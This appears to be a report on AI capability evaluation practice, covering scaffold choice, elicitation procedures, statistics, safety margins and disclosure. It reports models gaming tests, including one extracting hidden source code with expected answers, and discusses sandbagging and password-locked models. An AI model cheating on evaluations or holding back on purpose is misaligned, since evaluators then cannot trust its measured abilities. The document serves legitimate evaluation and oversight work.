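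Fixed test cycles and long-lasting certificates are poor examples to follow. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. An evaluator could state that its conclusion about a model holds only until someone publishes a scaffold that scores at least five points higher on the practice tasks. Everyone would then know when to retest. If nobody has built a better scaffold but the original turns out to have been broken, the duty to recall faulty work would apply.

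## Dividing the duties and checking that a scaffold is strong enough

Several sources point towards dividing the work among three parties. The developer would supply a baseline scaffold and advice on getting the most out of its model. The evaluator would run both that baseline and its own scaffold, then report both scores. A public body would set minimum checks that both scaffolds must pass.

### Which parts have support

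The developer's part is the best supported, because OpenAI already gives evaluators elicitation guidance and asks them for a Codex baseline.

The evaluator's share of the duties has some support in METR's March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. METR tells evaluators who have several versions of a scaffold to use the one that scores highest. They can run several and pick the best, or run a few and explain why they expect those to do best. Neither METR nor OpenAI says that every evaluator should build a second scaffold and publish both scores. That recommendation is an inference from how often tests with a single scaffold have underestimated what a model could do.

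The public body's role is based on a more general proposal. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, including the assumption that testers drew out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the justifications, and if one for a high-risk system was inadequate, development would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart don't specify any checks on scaffolds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guide from ten public bodies, includes some suitable checks, but it is only advice and formally excludes agents. Turning that advice into a required minimum for scaffolds is therefore another inference.

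Barnett and Thiergart also see a limit to what any such minimum could achieve. They think testers may be able to justify their elicitation when the danger is human misuse, because testers can be given a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and be allowed to train it, while the public gets only monitored access. But testers have to get close to the true limit of a model's ability if the danger is the model acting on its own, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for testers to show that they have.

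### Reading two scores together

Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The evaluator runs both scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same grading and budget, and makes enough attempts that chance has little effect.

| Developer's scaffold | Evaluator's scaffold | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 58% | The model crosses the threshold with two different methods | Rule out cheating |
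| 62% | 35% | The model crosses, and the evaluator's scaffold suits it badly | Rule out cheating, then find the fault before using that scaffold again |
| 35% | 62% | The model crosses, and the developer's own tests may understate it | Rule out cheating, then recheck the developer's other low scores |
| 33% | 35% | The model lacks the ability, both scaffolds share a fault, or the model is holding back | Look for causes that would affect both |
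| 20% | 46% | At least one scaffold is weak, and the better one may be too | Keep improving the better one, or use a larger safety margin |

The higher score decides the capability claim, as it does with any baseline.

Similar low scores from two scaffolds are the most reassuring result for a developer, but also the hardest to interpret. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds and found no clear difference. To make the comparison fair, it added messages telling the agents how much of their token budget was left, made the software retry requests that timed out, scanned the runs automatically for cheating, and had a person review those the scan flagged. Without these steps, the scores could have been similar only because two different faults lowered them by about the same amount.

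Even then, some failures were hard to classify. In one task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries with a script that didn't print the results. The cause could be a weakness of the model or a habit the scaffold encourages. Running the same task in the second scaffold helps to tell which.

A large gap between two scaffolds' scores is worrying even when both scores are low, because it shows that the scaffold matters for this model on these tasks. In an early experiment on GPT-4, METR (2024) found that two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent with the same model. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make performance worse by accident.

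### METR's procedure for elicitation

METR's guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which requires a model trained well enough to follow instructions and use tools, and the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at least let the model reason before acting, run commands and see their output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. If the model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than the previous generation did, the evaluator hasn't finished basic elicitation.

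The GPT-4 experiment suggests why basic training comes first. Before OpenAI trained it to be useful, the raw model solved about 5% of METR's 195 fairly easy tasks in the simple agent. After that training, it solved about 30% in the same agent. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model, so the measured gain from training may be too large. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench shows that scaffold effects may no longer be so small.

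The evaluator next runs the model on practice tasks and sorts the failures by how easily more work would fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | How to treat it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model refuses | Correct it |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure |
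| Tradeoff: a fix here could cause problems elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count what remains |

METR suggests recognising spurious failures in the model's behavior by whether they recur in the same direction and whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them. For example, always assuming that a user will finish the job is a spurious failure, while sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating the cost of a plan is probably a real one.

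The evaluator fixes what it can and repeats the practice runs until it has dealt with every spurious failure and either all the other major types of failure or the five most important ones. It then moves to the test tasks. If a spurious failure appears there, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

The choice between rerunning spurious failures and counting them as successes can decide the result. Suppose a model solves 16 of 40 test tasks (40%), and five of its failures are spurious. Counting those five as successes raises the score to 21 out of 40 (52.5%), which crosses a 50% threshold. If the evaluator reruns them instead and the model solves two, the score is 45%, below the threshold. Rerunning is more accurate, but counting them as successes is quicker and more cautious.

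The sorting also gives people room to shade the result. A developer would gain from calling a failure real, so METR wants each failed run to have a written explanation that a third party can check against the transcript. The guidelines also list warning signs:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
- Repeated runs of one task give wildly different scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
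- The score falls significantly after the testers exclude or redo some runs, which METR treats as evidence of gaming.
- The model does much better on the practice tasks than on the test tasks, which suggests that the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks.

METR recommends testing the procedure on a model whose ability is known. A harder version of the test uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable unless it sees a password. If the procedure works, the locked model should score as well as the unlocked one. This is one of the few checks that address sandbagging directly, although a model that learned on its own to hold back might be harder to unlock.

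METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation with them. It now follows much the same outline for its time horizons, so the procedure is at least workable. That doesn't show that the three types of failure are as distinct as METR assumed in the guidelines.

UK AISI describes its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot and look for egregious failures. They record failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The record would also help an outside reader judge how hard the testers had tried.

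### Keeping practice tasks out of the final score

Reporting the best of several scores exaggerates what a model can do, and the effect grows when there are few tasks. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each one independently on 40 tasks. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

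On average, the highest of five such scores is about 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

50 + 1.16 × 7.9 ≈ 59%

The winning scaffold was only the luckiest, but it looks nine points better than it is. If all five ran on the same 40 tasks, their errors would be partly correlated and the bias would be smaller. The two-scaffold arrangement is biased too. If both scaffolds are equally good and each runs on 40 independent tasks, the higher score will be about 4.5 points too high on average.

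Scoring the winner on held-out tasks, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished, brings its average back to 50%. The International Network recommends separate tuning and evaluation sets, plus a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves. The three sets must not overlap. The Network calls its suggested percentages for tuning and evaluation a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. Small sets are a problem for dangerous capability evaluations, which often have few tasks because each one takes experts a long time to build. An evaluator with 50 tasks that kept ten for the final test would get an unbiased but almost useless result, because if the model solved five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 76%. Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck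 in individual runs, but it doesn't make ten tasks representative of a whole field. An evaluator with a small set would do better to tune on harmless tasks that need similar skills and save most of the dangerous ones for the final score.

### Successes that come from cheating

Models sometimes get credit without doing the task, so a higher score isn't always a better measurement. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded them, as OpenAI recounts in its playbook. If a developer had set a threshold at 10 hours, only the first estimate would have exceeded it.

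Excluding cheating runs doesn't always produce a reliable measurement. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it discarded those runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

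METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, which matters when an evaluator compares two scaffolds. Suppose the model succeeds in 56 of 100 attempts with the developer's scaffold, nine of them by cheating, and in 51 of 100 with the evaluator's, one by cheating. The developer's scaffold leads by five points, but when cheating counts as failure, the scores are 47% and 50%, and only the evaluator's scaffold gets the model to a 50% threshold. Evaluators should therefore check both sets of runs for cheating before deciding which scaffold is stronger.

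A developer could also abuse this correction by calling genuine successes cheating to lower a danger score. METR's guidelines address the related risk of dismissing successes as the product of a faulty task. They recommend changing and rerunning the task only if the code has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. It would make sense to require similarly specific evidence for claims of cheating. If a report gives the score before and after the correction, readers can see how much the correction changed it.

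### Known scores and transcripts

Evaluators can catch some faults before the main test by trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published. The International Network suggests doing this with the exploratory tasks, mainly to check that the model is running properly, because the company hosting it may have compressed it, shortened its context window or formatted its messages wrongly.

Five tasks can reveal only large faults. If a developer reports an 80% success rate and the evaluator's model fails all five tasks, something is almost certainly wrong, since this would happen by chance only about 0.03% of the time. But a model that is working properly would solve three or fewer of the five about 26% of the time, so a larger sample would help detect smaller faults.

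Transcripts can show why two scores differ, but there may be too many to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If every transcript were 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work.

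Evaluators therefore use other models to scan the transcripts for refusals, cheating and signs that the model suspects it is being tested. The International Network advises checking a representative sample of the scan results against human judgements. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks that the agent solved with only one of the two scaffolds, where a scaffold fault is most likely to show up.

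### Safety margins and retests

These checks can't account for scaffolds that nobody has built yet, so METR's example protocol suggests a safety margin for later improvements. Those improvements might come from the developer before its next round of tests, or from outsiders, especially if someone steals the model's weights. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. The 8 points that METR gained on GPT-4 would be a poor choice of margin today, and METR expected substantial room for further improvement.

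A developer's own record is a better guide to how large the margin should be. Suppose better scaffolds raised the scores of its last three models by 6, 10 and 17 percentage points in the year after release, an average of 11. If a new model scores 36%, adding the average gain gives 47% and adding the largest gives 53%, so only the larger margin puts the model above a 50% threshold. The larger margin is more sensible when the harm would be severe, because the average would have been too small for one of the three earlier models.

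Another approach is to project the trend in time horizons. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If that doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 7 hours after six months, or about 15 hours starting from the top of the range. This is a generous margin for scaffolds alone, since most of the trend probably comes from better models.

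METR wants evaluators to state that they believe their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. It suggests checking both statements later by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the projection with what the model can do by then. An evaluator whose margins keep turning out too small should use larger ones.

A margin only has to last until the next test, so somebody has to decide when to test again. In 2024, AISI suggested doing so when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, when the developer changes the system significantly, and when outsiders find new ways to bring out the model's abilities. A longer context window would be a significant change, and a new agent framework from a third party would be a new way to bring out abilities.

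The developer will know about its own changes first, so it should start the retests prompted by those changes. It has less reason to look for scaffolds built by others that make its released model seem more dangerous. Evaluators and public bodies are more likely to look for them, and either should be able to trigger a retest, with the developer paying and providing access. AISI doesn't say who should have this power, so this division of duties is an inference.

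A five-point gain on practice tasks would be too sensitive a trigger if the comparison used few tasks. If an old and a new scaffold were equally good and each ran on 40 independent tasks, the new one would score at least five points higher by chance about a third of the time. Each scaffold would need about 800 runs for five points to equal two standard errors. A public body could run that comparison once on harmless tasks and share the result with every evaluator.

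### What the report has to disclose

Canada's AI safety institute sets out minimum contents for an evaluation report in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the Canadian government department that published it). Evaluators should give the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's list is more specific about scaffolds and budgets. Taken together and applied to two scaffolds, their advice would require a report to include:

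- the claim and the kind of misuser or deployment it covers
- the model version, its reasoning setting and which safeguards were on
- both scaffolds, with their versions, tools and any changes the evaluator made
- the limits on turns, tokens, attempts and time, along with the cost
- both scores with confidence intervals, before and after corrections for cheating
- the number of runs that refusals or broken tasks affected
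- whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped

The International Network would add the settings that evaluators tried and rejected. Confidence intervals matter because it is easy to read too much into small differences. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better.

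Conflicts of interest include the developer's power over the evaluator's report. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Knowing this helps readers judge a low score more sensibly.

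When some details are too dangerous to publish, the Canadian institute recommends different versions for different readers. The public could get the scores, budget and a general description. A government institute could get the scaffold itself, and the developer could get details of the weaknesses it needs to fix.

### Cost, delay and blurred responsibility

Running two scaffolds takes more resources than running one, mostly people's time. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review the results. A second scaffold adds more software that can break. METR's full elicitation procedure takes even longer. METR hoped a small, experienced team could finish it within a month, but most evaluators get less time than that before a release.

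An evaluator can save time by running the second scaffold on only part of the test. It should choose the hardest tasks and those closest to the threat, because the scaffold is most likely to affect the score on those. If the two scaffolds' scores on these tasks are far apart, the evaluator has a good reason to ask for more time.

Developers may reasonably object to the delay, since it keeps a useful model from people who would benefit, including those who defend networks. But much of the work can be done without the new model. The developer can hand over a frozen copy of its scaffold weeks earlier, and the evaluator can connect it to its tasks and find most of the bugs with an older model, although tuning still has to wait for the new one. If time runs out, the evaluator can report that its result is inconclusive, and the developer can delay the release or take the precautions it would need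 if the model had crossed the threshold.

A more serious objection is that when three parties each contribute something, each can blame the others. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over an open internet connection shows how two careful companies can both miss a fault. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing before the test who is responsible for what. The developer would be responsible for ensuring that its baseline works as well as the scaffold it uses in its own tests. The evaluator would be responsible for its own scaffold and for the conclusion, and the public body for ensuring that its minimum checks are adequate.

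Neither side is clearly responsible for the software that connects the developer's scaffold to the evaluator's tasks. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, it described its own connecting software as "still rough around the edges". The evaluator writes this software and so should maintain it. But the developer should have to confirm, before the real test begins, that its scaffold reaches an expected score on a few harmless agent tasks. After that check, the developer would find it hard to dismiss a high danger score as a fault in the connection, and the evaluator couldn't blame the baseline if the score was low.

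Teams can also end up doing only the minimum checks. A team could split its tasks correctly, read its transcripts and reproduce a published score while barely trying to improve its scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal helps because the developer would have to argue that the elicitation was adequate, and outside experts could reject that argument even if the team had completed every check.
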